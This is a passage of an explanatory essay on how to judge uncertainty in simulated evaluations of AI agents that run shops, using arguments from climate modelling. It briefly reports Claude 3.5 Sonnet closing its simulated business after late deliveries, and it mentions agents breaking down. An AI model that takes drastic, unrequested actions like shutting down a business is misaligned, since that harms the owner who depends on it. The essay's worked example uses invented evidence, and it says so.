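Suppose somebody measures the population as between 0.2995 and 0.3005, with every value in that range equally likely. After eight steps, the model predicts a population between 0.31 and 0.59, with a 31 per cent chance that it is above 0.5. Under the true rule, the population is between 0.22 and 0.48, so it can't be above 0.5. Running the model from thousands of starting values would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely.

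Frigg and colleagues apply this warning to detailed climate projections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from British projections published in 2009, which divided the country into 25-kilometre squares. Under medium emissions, the projections gave a 50 per cent chance that average summer rainfall in central London would be 20 to 30 per cent lower by 2080. Small errors in the underlying global model might matter a great deal at that level of detail.

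Winsberg and Goodwin replied in 2016 that this argument overstates the limitations of climate projections. An error that ruins a simple formula's predictions may not ruin a climate model's, because its effect depends on the model, the quantity being predicted and the time span. *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) argues that the mathematics behind the dispute doesn't show that small design errors quickly ruin the predictions of nonlinear models in general.

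The logistic map has no randomness, but an agent and its simulated world involve chance at almost every message, and this limits how fast errors can grow. Suppose each simulated reply has nearly the right probabilities, so that a real and a simulated run can be paired with only a chance δ of diverging at each message. After *n* messages, the probability of any outcome can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>*n*</sup>. These errors don't double at each step as they do in the logistic map.

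A simulated year contains so many messages, however, that the limit gives little reassurance. If δ is 1 in 1,000, a probability could be wrong by up to 95 percentage points after 3,000 messages. Lowering the limit to 3 points would require a δ of about 1 in 100,000, and no simulated customer is likely to be that accurate. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but that depends on how the agent and its world react to each other.

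Some simulation errors shrink over time, while others grow. An agent that buys too many drinks one week can buy fewer the next, so a small mistake in simulated sales may hardly affect the annual total. But if a customer who gets a discount tells ten colleagues, a simulator that slightly understates how often the agent agrees to discounts could greatly overstate its profits. A small difference in timing can also change the outcome, as when late deliveries led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to close its simulated business.

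The warning from Frigg and colleagues therefore applies better to predictions about a single agent-run shop after many months than to predictions of global temperature, which physical laws constrain. But Winsberg and Goodwin are right that the effect of an error depends on the quantity being predicted. Average sales across 1,000 shops may be predictable even if we can't predict when a particular shop will fail.

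An evaluator can investigate this by making small changes to the simulator's rules. For example, deliveries might arrive at 10 a.m. in one set of runs and 3 p.m. in another. If 6 of 60 shops break down under the first rule and 18 of 60 under the second, *p* is about 0.01, so the delivery time probably matters. The evaluator should find out when deliveries really arrive before publishing a failure rate. If many such changes barely affect the result, the evaluator has more reason to trust it, but only with respect to the errors those changes tested.

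### Reporting the result

The IPCC reports uncertainty on two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and "likely" means at least 66 per cent. Confidence depends on the type of evidence and on how much experts agree. In 2013, for example, the IPCC stated with medium confidence that global temperature in 2016–2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7°C above its 1986–2005 level.

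The two scales, likelihood and confidence, are useful for evaluating agents because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. An evaluator might estimate a 70 per cent chance of profit from 100 real shops or from one simulator with invented customers, but should have much less confidence in the second estimate.

Experts can also lower the probability assigned to a simulated range, as the IPCC did for global temperature in 2013. No formula determines the lower number, so an evaluator who does this should give reasons, such as evidence that simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones.

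In *Escape from Model-Land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true. A probability calculated there may not apply to the real world. If people can repeatedly compare predictions with new outcomes, they can use the record to correct the probability. For distant predictions without such a record, Thompson and Smith think experts have to judge how likely the model is to be badly wrong.

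Suppose the simulation gives a shop a 54 per cent chance of lasting the year, and experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the simulation is useless for this question. If it is useless, the shop's chance could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The overall chance is therefore between about 43 per cent (0.8 × 54) and 63 per cent (43 + 20). This range allows for the experts' doubts but not for error in the 54 per cent, which assumes a constant failure rate.

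Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify assigning any probability to an outcome. Gregor Betz, like Katzav, has argued that climate models may show only what could happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scientists treat the spread of model results as a range that nobody can rule out. The real range may be wider, because the models may not cover every plausible future. It can also be hard to tell whether a result that nobody has ruled out is really possible. A breakdown in a simulated shop would show a weakness that could matter in real shops if an ordinary late delivery caused it, but would show little about them if the cause was an impossible delivery date.

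The table states the result of the 60 simulated shops in each form. The supporting evidence and expert judgements are invented.

| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Simulation result | The agent ran 57 of 60 simulated shops for 30 days without a breakdown. |
| Likelihood and confidence | The agent is likely to run a real shop of this kind for 30 days without a breakdown (medium confidence, based on three simulators and a few real trials). |
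| Range with expert judgement | The simulation suggests that 86 to 99 per cent of shops would last 30 days. Experts give this range only a 66 per cent chance of containing the real figure, because the simulated customers are too cooperative. |
| Outside model-land | A shop has a 43 to 63 per cent chance of lasting a year, if the simulated failure rate stays constant. This allows for a 20 per cent chance that the simulation is useless for this question. |
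| Possibility | The agent can break down after an ordinary late delivery, as it did in three simulated shops. Nobody knows how often this would happen in real ones. |

The owner could use the statement of likelihood and confidence for the first month, since real trials can test it directly. The evidence may support only the statement about possibility for the twelfth month, but the owner can still act on it by having someone check the agent's orders whenever a delivery is late.
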